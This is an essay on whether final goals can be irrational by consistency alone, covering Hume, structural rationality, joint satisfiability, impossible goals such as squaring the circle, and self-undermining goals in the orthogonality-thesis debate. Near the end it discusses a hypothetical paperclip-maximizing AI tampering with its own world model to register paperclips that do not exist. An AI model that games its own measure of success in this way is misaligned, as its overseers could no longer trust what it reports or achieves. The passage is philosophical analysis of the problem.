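# Which final goals can be ruled out by consistency alone

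## What it means to test a final goal by consistency alone

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Philosophers disagree about whether such a goal can be irrational. On one view, the coherence-only standard, a final goal is irrational only when it is inconsistent, either internally or with the agent's other attitudes. A final goal could then be silly, or even wicked, without being irrational. Opponents hold that some final goals are irrational because of their content. The dispute belongs partly to ethics, where it bears on whether a consistent villain has made an error that an argument could show him. It also belongs to decision theory, which mostly takes an agent's preferences as given and works out what follows from them.

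Suppose Ada wants to draw a triangle with four sides, for its own sake. Ben wants to turn every pebble on a certain beach so that its paler side faces up, also for its own sake. Most people would call both goals foolish, but for different reasons. Nothing Ada could draw would count as success, and an observer can see this without any opinion about which drawings are worth making. Ben could finish in a few years, so to find fault with his goal, an observer has to claim that it doesn't matter which way up the pebbles lie, or doesn't matter enough to fill years of a life.

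Ada's trouble looks like a failure of structural rationality, which requires attitudes to fit together, whatever they are about. The complaint against Ben needs a substantive criterion, which faults a goal for its object, for instance because that object is worthless or bad. *Structural Rationality* (2023), Alex Worsnip and Benjamin Kiesewetter's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws the same line for belief. A woman's beliefs clash if she believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. A believer in astrology may have beliefs that fit together very well but are not supported by the evidence.

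### Final goals and the attitudes behind them

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it serves another goal. Ben wants gloves for turning over the pebbles, and if the pebbles turned themselves over, he would have no use for gloves. A means can be a part or a precondition of a goal, as well as a tool or a cause. Niko Kolodny and John Brunero's *Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) counts playing one measure as a means to playing a sonata, and registering for a conference as a means to attending it. A goal is final if the agent would still want it when it served no further purpose.

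The word "want" covers several attitudes, and the consistency requirements on them differ. A desire is a pull towards something, which may be weak and may never lead to action. A preference is for one thing over another, and Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, treats it as a disposition to choose the one over the other when the choice comes up. An intention commits the agent to acting, and Worsnip, in *What is (in)coherence?*, argues that this commitment is part of what an intention is. Someone who intends an end, and has all the relevant attitudes clearly in view, tends either to form an intention to take the means she believes necessary or to give up one of those attitudes. By contrast, someone can wish for something for years while knowing she will do nothing about it.

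*Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (Fullhart and Martinez, 2023) describes a party guest who wants to stay because the party is fun and wants to leave because they have to get up early. Nobody would call this guest irrational, though they would be if they intended both to stay and to leave. So a conflict between two goals may be a fault or an ordinary part of having more than one interest, depending on what kind of attitude the goals are. This is a problem for testing final goals by consistency, because philosophers have worked out the rules of consistency mainly for beliefs and intentions, while the final goals they argue about are mostly desires and preferences.

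### Hume and the scratched finger

The most famous denial that reason can judge final goals comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the ...". He said the same of choosing your own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, and of preferring what you admit is your lesser good to your greater.

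Hume argues that a belief contradicts reason when it misrepresents how things are. He calls a passion, his word for any desire or emotion, "an original existence". Being angry, like being thirsty or tall, doesn't represent anything, so it can't contradict reason in this way.

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man fears a burglar in an empty house. Or the agent, mistaken about causes and effects, may choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, Hume adds, the judgment is strictly speaking what is unreasonable, not the passion. Someone may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and the longing stops once he is convinced of his mistake. The will to take a means is likewise "only secondary" and ends when the agent stops believing that the means will work.

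Ben has neither fault, since he has no false beliefs about pebbles and his method of turning them works. But Hume's position differs slightly from the coherence-only standard, although the two often go under one name. Both of the faults he allows are false beliefs, and a person's false beliefs can be perfectly consistent with each other. An agent can also be incoherent while all his beliefs are true. Lee (2025), in *Brunero’s Non-Normative Disjunctivism and Means-Ends Reasoning*, uses the example of a man who intends to visit Venice, believes that he must buy a ticket to get there, and does not intend to buy one. His belief about tickets may be true, so neither of Hume's faults covers his case. Nor does either cover the man who prefers his acknowledged lesser good, although many present-day philosophers would say that his preference clashes with his judgment of what is best. The coherence-only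 standard therefore counts some combinations of attitudes as faults that Hume does not, but it does not count a belief as a fault merely because it is false.

There is a further difficulty with borrowing Hume's argument. If a passion really had no more reference to an object than a man's height does, a final goal could not contradict itself, since it would have no content to do the contradicting with. Ada's goal plainly has a content: it is a goal that there be a certain figure. Anyone who wants to say that Ada has gone wrong by the standard of consistency has to give up Hume's premise about passions, even while keeping his tolerance of odd preferences. (Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal, is a claim about which minds could exist and leaves open whether their goals are at fault.)

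### Structural rationality and wide-scope requirements

Worsnip's book *Fitting Things Together* (2021) offers three hallmarks of failures like the traveller's, and cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrate them. First, an observer can detect the failure without knowing the agent's circumstances or evidence. Whether it is sensible to aim for medical school depends on one's prospects, the costs and much else, but a person who intends to go, believes that she must take the entrance exam and does not intend to take it is incoherent whatever her situation. Second, people who disagree deeply about other things can agree that someone is incoherent. If Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate, a left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but both can see that the two beliefs conflict. Third,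 the incoherence depends on a pattern that one can write down in schematic letters. For example, believing p and believing not-p is incoherent whatever p may be.

The complaint against Ben does poorly by these criteria. Someone who thought the look of a beach mattered a great deal would reject the complaint. It would also no longer apply if Ben wanted to feed every hungry child in a certain town instead of turning every pebble on a certain beach, even though the goal would have the same structure and differ only in its object.

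Many philosophers hold that the rules against incoherence are wide-scope requirements, each of which bans a combination of attitudes and does not say which of them to give up. Brunero gives the rule for means and ends this form. Applied to the traveller, with square brackets to show how far the requirement reaches, it comes out as:

*Rationality requires that [if he intends to visit Venice, and believes that he will do so only if he intends to buy a ticket, then he intends to buy a ticket].*

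A narrow-scope version moves the bracket:

*If he intends to visit Venice, and believes that he will do so only if he intends to buy a ticket, then rationality requires that [he intends to buy a ticket].*

The two versions sound alike but have different consequences. On the narrow-scope version, if the traveller has the intention and the belief, rationality requires him to intend to buy the ticket. On the wide-scope version, it requires only that he resolve the inconsistency, which he can do by intending to buy the ticket, dropping his intention to go to Venice, or ceasing to believe that he needs a ticket.

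Kolodny and Mark Schroeder, among others, object to treating all ways of resolving the conflict as equally rational. A person who believes that she ought to do something, and drops the belief merely because she does not intend to do it, seems less rational than a person who forms the intention because of the belief. Defenders of wide scope reply that the ban on having the belief without the intention need not explain this difference, because separate rules govern which attitudes one may base on which. The reply seems fair, but it implies that something other than the ban must settle which attitude should change. The obvious candidate is the agent's reasons for the attitudes.

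The choice of scope matters a good deal for final goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, who intends to do it, and who knows that intending to press a certain button is necessary and sufficient for doing so. On the narrow-scope version, rationality requires him to intend to press the button. On the wide-scope version, he can satisfy the requirement either by giving up his intention to start the war or by intending to press the button, and the requirement doesn't favour either option.

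Whether someone is incoherent also depends on exactly what they believe. A dentist can coherently intend to remove a tooth and believe that this will hurt without intending to cause pain, because she expects the tooth to come out whether or not she aims at the pain. A student can coherently intend to earn a doctorate without yet intending to submit the final paperwork, if she trusts herself to form that intention in time. The traveller is incoherent only if he believes that he must now intend to buy the ticket, say because sales close tonight.

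### The joint satisfiability test

A list of banned combinations leaves open what they have in common. Fullhart and Martinez propose a single test, joint satisfiability, which they offer as an account of what coherence is. They begin with a psychological profile, a partial list of the attitudes an agent has and lacks at one time. The profile is coherent if there is a logically possible world that meets two conditions:

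1. the world satisfies every attitude on the list, and
2. the list is still a correct description of the agent's mind in that world.

A world satisfies a belief if the belief is true there. It satisfies an intention if the agent carries the intention out there.

A tourist has inconsistent beliefs if they believe both that the museum opens on Mondays and that it does not. No possible world makes both beliefs true, so the profile fails condition 1.

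Intentions can fail the same condition in two ways. If the tourist intends to enter the museum on Monday and also intends not to, logic alone rules out a world in which she does both. Intentions can also be inconsistent given a belief. Suppose she intends to have dinner in Venice and to hear a concert in Padua on the same evening, but believes she cannot do both. The two intentions are logically consistent, but her belief is false in any world where she carries out both, so no world satisfies all three attitudes.

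Condition 2 is needed for the case of the missing means. The traveller intends to visit Venice and believes that he will get there only if he now intends to buy a ticket, but he does not intend to buy one. A world cannot satisfy a missing intention, so condition 1 applies only to his intention to visit Venice and his belief about the ticket. Both are satisfied in some world where he reaches Venice and the belief is true. But in any such world he must now intend to buy a ticket, or the belief would be false, so his attitudes there differ from those on the original list.

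Condition 2 has a consequence for beliefs that Fullhart and Martinez call surprising. Someone who believes p and believes that if p then q, but has no belief about q, passes the test, because both of her beliefs can be true while she has no belief about q. She fails only if she also wants to believe q if and only if it is true. That desire is about her own mind, so it can't be satisfied if her two beliefs are true and she still has no belief about q.

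The test allows akrasia, or intending to act against one's own belief about what one ought to do, which many philosophers regard as a standard case of incoherence. Suppose Ben agrees with his critics that he ought to be doing something else with his life, but still intends to go on turning pebbles. He passes the test because there is a possible world in which his belief is true and he turns every pebble anyway. Fullhart and Martinez are inclined to accept this result and deny that akrasia is incoherent. They also offer an alternative for those who cannot accept it. If believing that one ought to do something necessarily involves intending to do it, then Ben has two contradictory intentions and fails the test.

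On Worsnip's rival account, a set of attitudes is incoherent if it is part of the nature of those attitudes that anyone who has them tends to give up at least one under full transparency, that is, while consciously aware of having them all. Suppose a woman says that she intends to tell a friend about a partner's infidelity, that the only way to do it is to phone today, and that she has no intention of phoning today. Either some part of her mind is hidden from her or she does not really intend to tell the friend. Fullhart and Martinez accept that the tendency to give up an attitude is a good symptom of incoherence, but they think the account is circular. On their view, people revise such attitudes by reasoning, and they reason because they have realised that the attitudes cannot all fit the world.

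The two accounts also differ on particular cases. Way (2022), reviewing Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together*, finds it hard to imagine a person who has p and "if p then q" clearly in mind and feels no pull towards q. This suggests Worsnip's account rules out believing both without believing q, which joint satisfiability allows.

Brunero's account is closer to Fullhart and Martinez's. In *Instrumental rationality* he explains the ban on means-ends incoherence by the constitutive aims of the attitudes, truth for belief and controlled action for intention. Lee compares such an aim to the function of the liver: filtering the blood is part of what makes something a liver. The traveller is bound to have an attitude that fails at its job, since either his belief is false or his intention does not get him to Venice. Brunero does not extend this explanation to akrasia or to circular preferences, however,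 and where the fault lies partly in an attitude that the agent lacks, he looks to the mechanisms that form beliefs. Fullhart and Martinez get the same work out of condition 2. (Whether a failure of this kind gives anyone a reason to change is a separate dispute.)

### One goal and no combination

Writers on structural rationality usually say that its norms constrain combinations of attitudes, or the structure of a mind rather than its contents. If so, it is hard to see how those norms could rule out any final goal. Ada's one goal is not a combination of attitudes, and the problem with it seems to be its content.

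The slogan is too strong. John Broome holds that a single belief in a proposition of the form "p and not-p" is irrational by itself, and Worsnip agrees that an incoherent set may have only one member. The joint satisfiability test can also be applied to a single attitude. An intention to draw a four-sided triangle fails it because no possible world satisfies that intention.

But the answer stretches the idea of form. Anyone can see that "p and not-p" is contradictory without knowing what p stands for, but seeing that "four-sided triangle" is contradictory requires knowing what a triangle is. Fink holds that attitudes are irrational when they cannot all succeed, and deliberately counts more than formal contradictions. For example, "Peter is a bachelor" does not formally entail that Peter is unmarried, yet it cannot be true unless he is. Fink adds that the impossibility must be transparent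 to the person, which would excuse somebody who had never learned what a triangle was. The further the test moves from logical form, the more it depends on knowledge of what the goal is about, and at some point it is no longer formal.

Conflicting desires are closer to Ben's case. On the simplest reading, a world satisfies a desire when the agent gets what she wants in that world. Fullhart and Martinez point out that the party guest's two desires are instrumental, one serving fun and the other rest, and that fun and rest do not normally conflict. They accept that an agent is incoherent when her conflicting desires are non-instrumental. This is hard to believe in general. A mother whose two children perform at the same hour in different towns may want to hear each of them for its own sake, and she seems to have made no mistake.

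Fullhart and Martinez have a second reading, on which a world satisfies a desire if the thing desired is in fact desirable there. Ada would pass on this reading, because both concerts can be desirable in the same world, but Ben might not. If turning pebbles is worthless, his desire fails to fit the actual world. If it is worthless in every possible world, as someone might well hold about basic truths of value, his single goal looks as unsatisfiable as Ada's did on the first reading. He still passes if any logically possible world counts, since "turning pebbles is desirable" is not a contradiction, but he fails if the range of possible worlds is narrower. Ruling him out on these grounds would be described as a finding of inconsistency, but it would depend on a premise about the worth of turning pebbles.

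The remaining way to rule out a goal is to show that it conflicts with the agent's other attitudes, such as a belief that the goal is unattainable or a desire the agent has at another time. Consistency norms apply here because they prohibit combinations of attitudes. But the prohibition is wide-scope, so the agent can always comply by keeping the goal and giving up whatever conflicts with it. To rule out the goal itself, one would have to show that the agent cannot give up the other attitude, or has better reason to keep it than the goal.

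## Squaring the circle and other logically impossible goals

Anyone who knows what a triangle is can see that drawing one with four sides is impossible. Other impossible goals look reasonable for centuries. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, in a finite number of steps, using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge.

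Hobbes claimed to have squared the circle in *De Corpore* (1655), and the mathematician John Wallis attacked his geometry in print the same year, as Graves (1999) recounts in *Squaring the Circle*. Hobbes withdrew that proof and offered others, and the quarrel lasted until he died in 1679, according to the historian William Ashworth. Andrew Boyd, of the University of Houston, points out that Hobbes himself had asked in *Leviathan* who could be so stupid as to make a mistake in geometry and persist in it after someone else had detected it. Jesseph argues in *Geometry, Religion and Politics* that Wallis mainly wanted to destroy Hobbes's standing as an authority on politics and religion. So Hobbes may have wanted the construction partly as a means of defending his reputation. Suppose, though, that he wanted it for its own sake.

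Wallis could show that Hobbes's constructions failed, but nobody at the time could show that every construction must fail. A circle of radius 1 has area π, so a square with the same area needs sides of length √π. Each step with compass and straightedge amounts to solving a linear or quadratic equation, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel showed that every length constructed this way is algebraic, meaning that it solves a polynomial equation with rational coefficients. If √π were algebraic, π would be algebraic too.

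In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is transcendental, meaning that it is not algebraic. He showed that raising e to any algebraic power except 0 gives a transcendental number. Suppose π were algebraic. Then iπ, where i is the square root of −1, would also be algebraic, and e^(iπ) would be transcendental. But e^(iπ) equals −1, which is algebraic. So π is transcendental, and nobody can square the circle with Hobbes's tools, a compass and straightedge.

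### A conjecture disproved in 2026

A recent case comes from the geometry of polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons and cubes. One can get from any corner of a cube to any other along at most three edges. Warren Hirsch asked whether, on a polytope with d dimensions and n flat sides, n − d edges are always enough. For the cube, that is 6 − 3 = 3. The answer is no. In *The Hirsch conjecture*, Santos describes the counterexample he announced in May 2010, 53 years after the conjecture was made. Mathematicians then turned to the weaker polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n and d.

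Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some researchers expected this weaker claim to be true, others expected it to be false, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes Polymath3, a collaborative project he ran in 2010 to prove or disprove it. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Huiberts reports, citing an AI model's output, that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, so nobody would have found it by trying examples.

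Suppose one member of a project like Kalai's wants above all to prove the conjecture, and another wants to find out whether it is true. They might have read the same papers and tried the same ideas for sixteen years. But the first member's goal was impossible all along, and neither of them had any way of knowing it.

### Impossibilities that only a proof reveals

An agent's attitudes pass the joint satisfiability test if some possible world satisfies them all while the agent still has them. Hobbes's intention to square the circle fails by itself, because no possible world contains the construction he intended to carry out. This looks like a success for the coherence-only standard, since it rules out a single final goal without any premise about whether squaring circles is worthwhile.

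It is less clear that Hobbes's fault was structural. An observer is supposed to be able to detect structural faults from the agent's attitudes alone. Even with a complete list of Hobbes's attitudes, Wallis would not have known that the intention to square the circle was unsatisfiable, because the mathematics he needed was two centuries away. Hobbes also understood the words, unlike someone who had never learned what a triangle was.

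The same reasoning also causes a problem for beliefs. If no possible world contains a squared circle, then no possible world makes any mathematical falsehood true. People who believed the Hirsch conjecture, which was later disproved, were therefore incoherent, just like someone who believes that a museum both opens and does not open on Mondays. This is hard to accept, since they seem simply to have been wrong about a difficult question. One could avoid the result by counting a world as possible whenever its description contains no formal contradiction of the form "p and not-p". But this would allow Ada's four-sided triangle as well as Hobbes's squared circle, since neither description contains a formal contradiction.

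A more promising answer adds a condition about what the agent can see, as Fink does in requiring that the impossibility be transparent to the person. Verdejo (2020), in *Norms for pure desire*, does something similar for desires, proposing among others these two norms:

- *Consistent Desire*: if you desire p, you ought not to desire not-p.
- *Desire Conjunction Equivalence*: you ought to desire "p and q" if and only if you desire p and desire q.

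Both norms are wide-scope, and together they rule out some single impossible desires. Someone who wants a table to be both round and square ought, by the norm about conjunctions, to want it round and to want it square, and these two desires clash. But Verdejo applies the norms only where the agent thinks of the contents in a way that makes their logical relations plain. Wanting someone to drink water does not commit you to wanting them to drink H2O if you have never made the connection. By the same reasoning, Hobbes violated neither norm in wanting to square the circle, because nothing he had in mind made it plain that a compass and straightedge could not produce √π.

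Fullhart and Martinez could resist this. Their definition of coherence does not mention what the agent has noticed. They say only that an agent will be disposed to revise her attitudes if it is transparent to her that no possible world satisfies them all. So they could call Hobbes's intention incoherent, just as an argument can be invalid before anyone notices the flaw, and add that he was not to blame. This is consistent, but it weakens the criticism. Calling a goal irrational is usually a complaint about the person who has it, and on this view the complaint applies only once the person is in a position to see the problem.

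How hard a problem is to see has little to do with how long it takes to state. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, about when one can reverse a map built from polynomials, in 1939. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Fable 5, refuted it with a counterexample 216 characters long. For 87 years, then, a text message could have shown that the goal of proving the conjecture was hopeless. It would be odd if the goal had been structurally defective all that time merely because such a message could have existed. The counterexample changed only what people had reason to believe.

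Lindemann's proof makes the charge against a circle-squarer easier to make. Anyone who accepts the proof and still intends to square the circle breaks the familiar rule against intending to do something while believing that one will not or cannot do it. But this rule, too, is wide-scope, so a circle-squarer can comply by rejecting the proof. Edwin Goodwin, an amateur mathematician, announced in 1894 that he had squared the circle, by a method that in effect made π equal to 3.2. His intention may have been consistent with his beliefs. To show that he should have given up the goal rather than the belief that it was impossible, a critic must show that Lindemann's proof is correct and that Goodwin had no good reason to doubt it. This criticism goes beyond consistency because it relies on evidence, but it does not depend on any view about what is worth wanting.

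### Physical impossibility and the expectation of failure

A cyclist who intends to ride faster than light has a physically impossible goal. On the usual view, the laws of physics could have been different, so she succeeds in some logically possible world, and her intention alone passes the joint satisfiability test. If she also believes that she cannot do it, the intention and belief together fail the test, because there is no possible world where she rides that fast and the belief is true.

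In this respect the cyclist is no worse off than a beginner who intends to beat a chess champion tomorrow but believes she will lose. Winning would break no law of logic or physics, but it would make her belief false. She could avoid this conflict between intention and belief by intending only to play as well as she can. Being unsure of the result would also be enough if, as Fullhart and Martinez think, people who intend to do something need not believe they will succeed, as long as they don't believe they will fail. Researchers who are not confident that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is true could thus coherently intend to prove it.

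The standard of consistency for desires is looser, or ought to be. Fullhart and Martinez accept that a person is incoherent if she desires something non-instrumentally and believes that it will not happen. By that standard, a football supporter is incoherent if she wants her team to win for its own sake and expects it to lose. Verdejo takes the opposite view, that people can passionately desire what they are certain is impossible, such as that someone they love should never die. That seems right, because a mourner doesn't become more rational by ceasing to wish that the dead person were alive.

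On Fullhart and Martinez's second reading, a desire fits the world if its object is desirable there. This gives a better result, since the supporter's desire can fit a world in which her team loses if winning would still have been good. But then Hobbes's desire might fit the world too. A construction that squared the circle could be desirable, in the sense that it would be beautiful to have one, even though none exists. Anyone who finds this coherent can still allow even a logically impossible final goal, provided it is a wish and not an intention.

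### How an impossible goal affects choice

Decision theory, by contrast, deals with preferences and credences (degrees of confidence between 0 and 1). Suppose that Clara cares only about squaring the circle, and that success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. The expected utility of an action is then the probability that it leads to success, which is Clara's credence that the construction is possible multiplied by her chance of finding it if it is.

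| Clara's action | Chance of finding the construction if it is possible | Expected utility at credence 0.01 | Expected utility at credence 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study geometry for a year | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Experiment at weekends | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Go fishing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Clara should study geometry whether her credence that the circle can be squared is 0.9, 0.01 or one in a billion, because changing the credence multiplies every action's expected value by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. At credence 0 every action ties, so she has no more reason to go fishing than to study.

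Nothing in the last column is contradictory. Being indifferent between all of one's options is unusual but consistent. The goal no longer affects what Clara chooses. If she also likes fish, she will go fishing, exactly as she would if she had never heard of squaring the circle. So intending to square the circle conflicts with believing it impossible, but preferring to square it does not.

The standard axioms of probability, however, require credence 1 in every tautology. If mathematical truths count as logical truths, Clara's credence of 0.01 is a mistake. Fullhart and Martinez explain why in terms of accuracy. Credences are incoherent if some alternative set would be more accurate in every possible world. If inaccuracy is measured by squared error, Clara's credences of 0.01 in "the construction is possible" and 0.99 in its negation score 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002 in every possible world, whereas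 credences of 0 and 1 would score 0. By this strict standard, an impossible goal can guide only an agent whose credences are incoherent. But the axioms make no allowance for having to wait for a proof. By the same standard, everyone who was undecided about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture before November 2026 had incoherent credences, even though being undecided was the sensible response to what they knew.

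Clara can also avoid the problem by wanting something slightly different, such as for the area of her square to be as close as possible to the area of the circle. If she loses utility in proportion to the error, her actions differ in value even if she is certain that the error will never reach zero. Adam Kochański published a construction in 1685 that gives a value which first differs from π in the fifth decimal place. Srinivasa Ramanujan published a more accurate one in 1914. For a circle 8,000 miles across, the length it gives is off by less than a twelfth of an inch.

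Taken literally, "as close as possible" is still unattainable, because every inexact construction can be improved on. Clara needs only to rank constructions by their error, with smaller always better, or to limit the number of steps. A limit leaves finitely many constructions from the given points, so at least one has the smallest error. Similarly, a mathematician can give up on proving a whole conjecture and try to prove as many cases of it as she can. Samal (2007), in *Hirsch Conjecture (Solved)*, notes that the original Hirsch conjecture holds in up to three dimensions and for polytopes whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates.

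But settling for an approximation gives Clara a new goal. Hobbes claimed an exact construction, and a very good approximation would not have satisfied him. Consistency permits him to care about approximations instead, but doesn't require it.

### Two final goals that cannot both be met

Two goals can be impossible to achieve together even if each is possible separately. Suppose two strangers are drowning and a bystander has time to save only one. She wants each of them to live, for his own sake. There is a possible world in which she saves both, so her goals conflict only given her belief that she can't.

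If conflicting non-instrumental desires are always incoherent, then the bystander is incoherent, and so is the mother whose two children perform at the same hour. The bystander could become coherent by no longer wanting the second stranger to live, but that would not make her more rational. Fullhart and Martinez might reply that her only final goal is to save lives, and that she wants to save each man only as a means to it. That may be true of some bystanders, but not of one who cares about each man separately. Fullhart and Martinez illustrate genuine conflict with a person who desires sleep more than fun and fun more than sleep. Such a person does seem incoherent, but she has two opposed rankings, whereas the bystander need not rank the strangers at all.

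Verdejo has a better way of dividing the cases. He discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who wants to play basketball today and to finish a chapter today, and knows he can't do both. Verdejo finds no inconsistency here, because the content of neither desire excludes the other, and the same goes for the bystander. He does find one in Fiora, who wants a table to be round and also wants it to be square, because the conflict follows from what she wants, not from what she knows about her circumstances.

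Even a direct contradiction between desires may be reasonable, though. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, consider someone who wants to have a child and also wants not to have one. She looks forward to raising a child, but values her freedom and worries about what kind of life the child would have. They argue that it is fitting to desire whatever is good in some respect, and that having a child and not having one can both be good in some respect. A person with only one of the two desires would be missing something. Verdejo would answer that a person with both is less than fully rational. He imagines George Clooney asking a woman "would you marry me?" and her replying that she wants to and also wants not to. Verdejo thinks she ought to say that she doesn't know what she wants.

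But she may know perfectly well that she wants both, and be unsure only which would be better.

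## Wanting to become stupid and other goals that undermine their own pursuit

Facts about circles made it impossible for Hobbes, or anyone else, to square the circle. With some other goals, the trouble comes from the agent's having the goal or from what achieving it does to the agent.

A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom (2012) gives this example in *The Superintelligent Will* as an exception to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence. Another exception is that a very simple mind may lack the memory for a very complicated goal.

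Bostrom regards such constraints as weak. Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, disagrees, arguing that no agent can carry on as it is if its purpose undermines itself, and that innumerable purposes do. But there are also innumerable purposes that don't undermine themselves, so counting them won't settle how strong the constraints are. It is also unclear whether "undermines itself" means that achieving the goal would end its pursuit, that aiming at the goal makes it less likely, or that the goal can come true only by not coming true. A goal can have one of these problems without being inconsistent.

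### Exceptions to the orthogonality thesis

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis but concedes at the start that it, "taken literally, is false". One exception is an agent that wants to be much less efficient, meaning much less skilled at achieving goals. In the draft he posted on a forum, the agent wants to be an idiot. Another exception is an agent that wants to impress people who want it to be an idiot. Armstrong thinks such agents might start out at any level of intelligence but would not stay there long. He also finds it hard to see how they could have become intelligent in the first place.

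His stranger example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system of a certain kind, strong enough for basic arithmetic, has a true statement it cannot prove. Suppose an agent can prove exactly the theorems of one such system, and becoming more intelligent means moving to a stronger one. The more intelligent agent can't prove its own Gödel statement, and the present agent, which can prove less, can't prove it either. After enough improvements the agent could prove that statement, but "the being I would be if I were more intelligent" would then refer to a different being with a different Gödel statement.

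Armstrong therefore defends the restricted thesis that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complex for the agent to work with and does not refer intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence. The second condition excludes more than it needs to. It rules out wanting to be as intelligent as possible, even though an agent with that goal has every reason to stay intelligent.

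Armstrong also does not exclude goals according to whether they are consistent. In a footnote, he allows even logically impossible goals. An intelligent agent could try to disprove modus ponens (the rule that "q" follows from "p" and "if p then q") within classical logic. It would soon realise that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which he notes mathematicians have occasionally attempted. By the same reasoning, an agent could want to prove the Gödel statement of its more intelligent self and never succeed.

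In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) distinguish two versions of the thesis. On the strong version, more or less any goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence in every environment. On the weak version, the two need only be compatible in some environment. The desire to be stupid is a problem for the strong version but not for the weak one, since an agent that can't alter its own mind could stay intelligent and keep wanting to be stupid indefinitely.

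*Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2019) lists self-referential contradictions among four challenges to the orthogonality thesis and to the related claim that agents with very different final goals will adopt similar instrumental ones. Häggström judges the challenges "far from conclusive", though he thinks they show that the scope of the theory needs clarifying. The Philosophical Disquisitions podcast interview *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (2019) discusses self-referential goals and incoherent goals as separate problems. They should be separate, because a woman who wants to be fitter has a coherent goal that refers to herself.

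One could still argue that self-reference causes trouble for nearly every ambitious goal. Take an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To plan well, it needs an accurate model of the world, which must include the AI itself because it is a powerful part of that world. The AI could then tamper with the model to make it show vast numbers of paperclips that don't exist. To prevent this, the argument goes, the AI's final goal must include keeping its model accurate, so the goal cannot be just anything.

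This doesn't follow, because an AI that wants actual paperclips will judge the plan to tamper using its current, accurate model, and will predict that the plan produces hardly any. It therefore has an instrumental reason to keep the model accurate and needs no extra final goal. If it tampers anyway, then, as Miller and colleagues say of similar cases, we were mistaken about its goal, which was a high number on the counter all along. An agent whose goal does concern its own intelligence can avoid undermining that goal by building a separate, highly intelligent machine to serve it. For example, an agent that wanted to be stupid could leave such a machine in charge of keeping it stupid.

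### Goals that end their own pursuit

Suppose Dora wants to be stupid for its own sake, and has a drug that would make her stupid. She expects to live another forty years. If she takes the drug today, her family will notice, and doctors will reverse the effect within a year. If she first spends five years earning money and moving somewhere nobody will interfere, she can be stupid for the remaining thirty-five.

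If Dora wants to be stupid for as long as possible, she should first stay clever for five years. She will take the drug today only if she can't bear to wait, so the word "urgent" matters a good deal in Bostrom's example. Her case also suggests an answer to Armstrong's question about how an agent with this goal could have become intelligent, since intelligence is useful to Dora until the day she gives it up.

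Her goal passes the joint satisfiability test, which applies to her attitudes at one time. Today she intends to be stupid in five years, and in a world where she carries out the plan, she still has that intention today. The result doesn't depend on what happens to the intention after she takes the drug.

It is also not odd for a goal to end when the agent achieves it. Someone who wants to finish a long novel stops wanting to once she has finished it. Achieving a goal can also leave the agent unable to do anything more, as when a mother dies saving her child, and nobody thinks that her goal was incoherent. Bostrom argues that agents generally have an instrumental reason to protect their final goals from change, since an agent that still has a goal tomorrow is more likely to act on it then. But once Dora is securely stupid, she no longer needs the goal. Losing it would be a fault only if agents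 had to keep their final goals as long as they can, and consistency at a time does not require that.

One could object that Dora will lose the ability to pursue everything else she cares about. If she also wants to see her grandchildren grow up and understand what they say, she has to weigh one goal against the other, as people with more than one interest usually do. If she cares about nothing else, there is nothing to weigh. One could still object that stupidity is not worth wanting, or that reason is worth keeping, but that objection relies on a substantive criterion rather than consistency.

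Even people who value their reason may do well to lose it for a while. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a robber who breaks into a house and threatens to shoot the owner's children one by one unless the owner opens a safe containing gold. The police are at least fifteen minutes away, and if the owner hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway so that nobody can describe his car. The owner swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and so asks the robber to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, and the robber can only run. Parfit thinks that any plausible theory of rationality would approve of taking the drug, although the owner's behaviour afterwards is irrational. The owner wants irrationality only as a means, whereas Dora wants stupidity for itself, but his case shows that using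 one's reason to get rid of that reason need not be a mistake.

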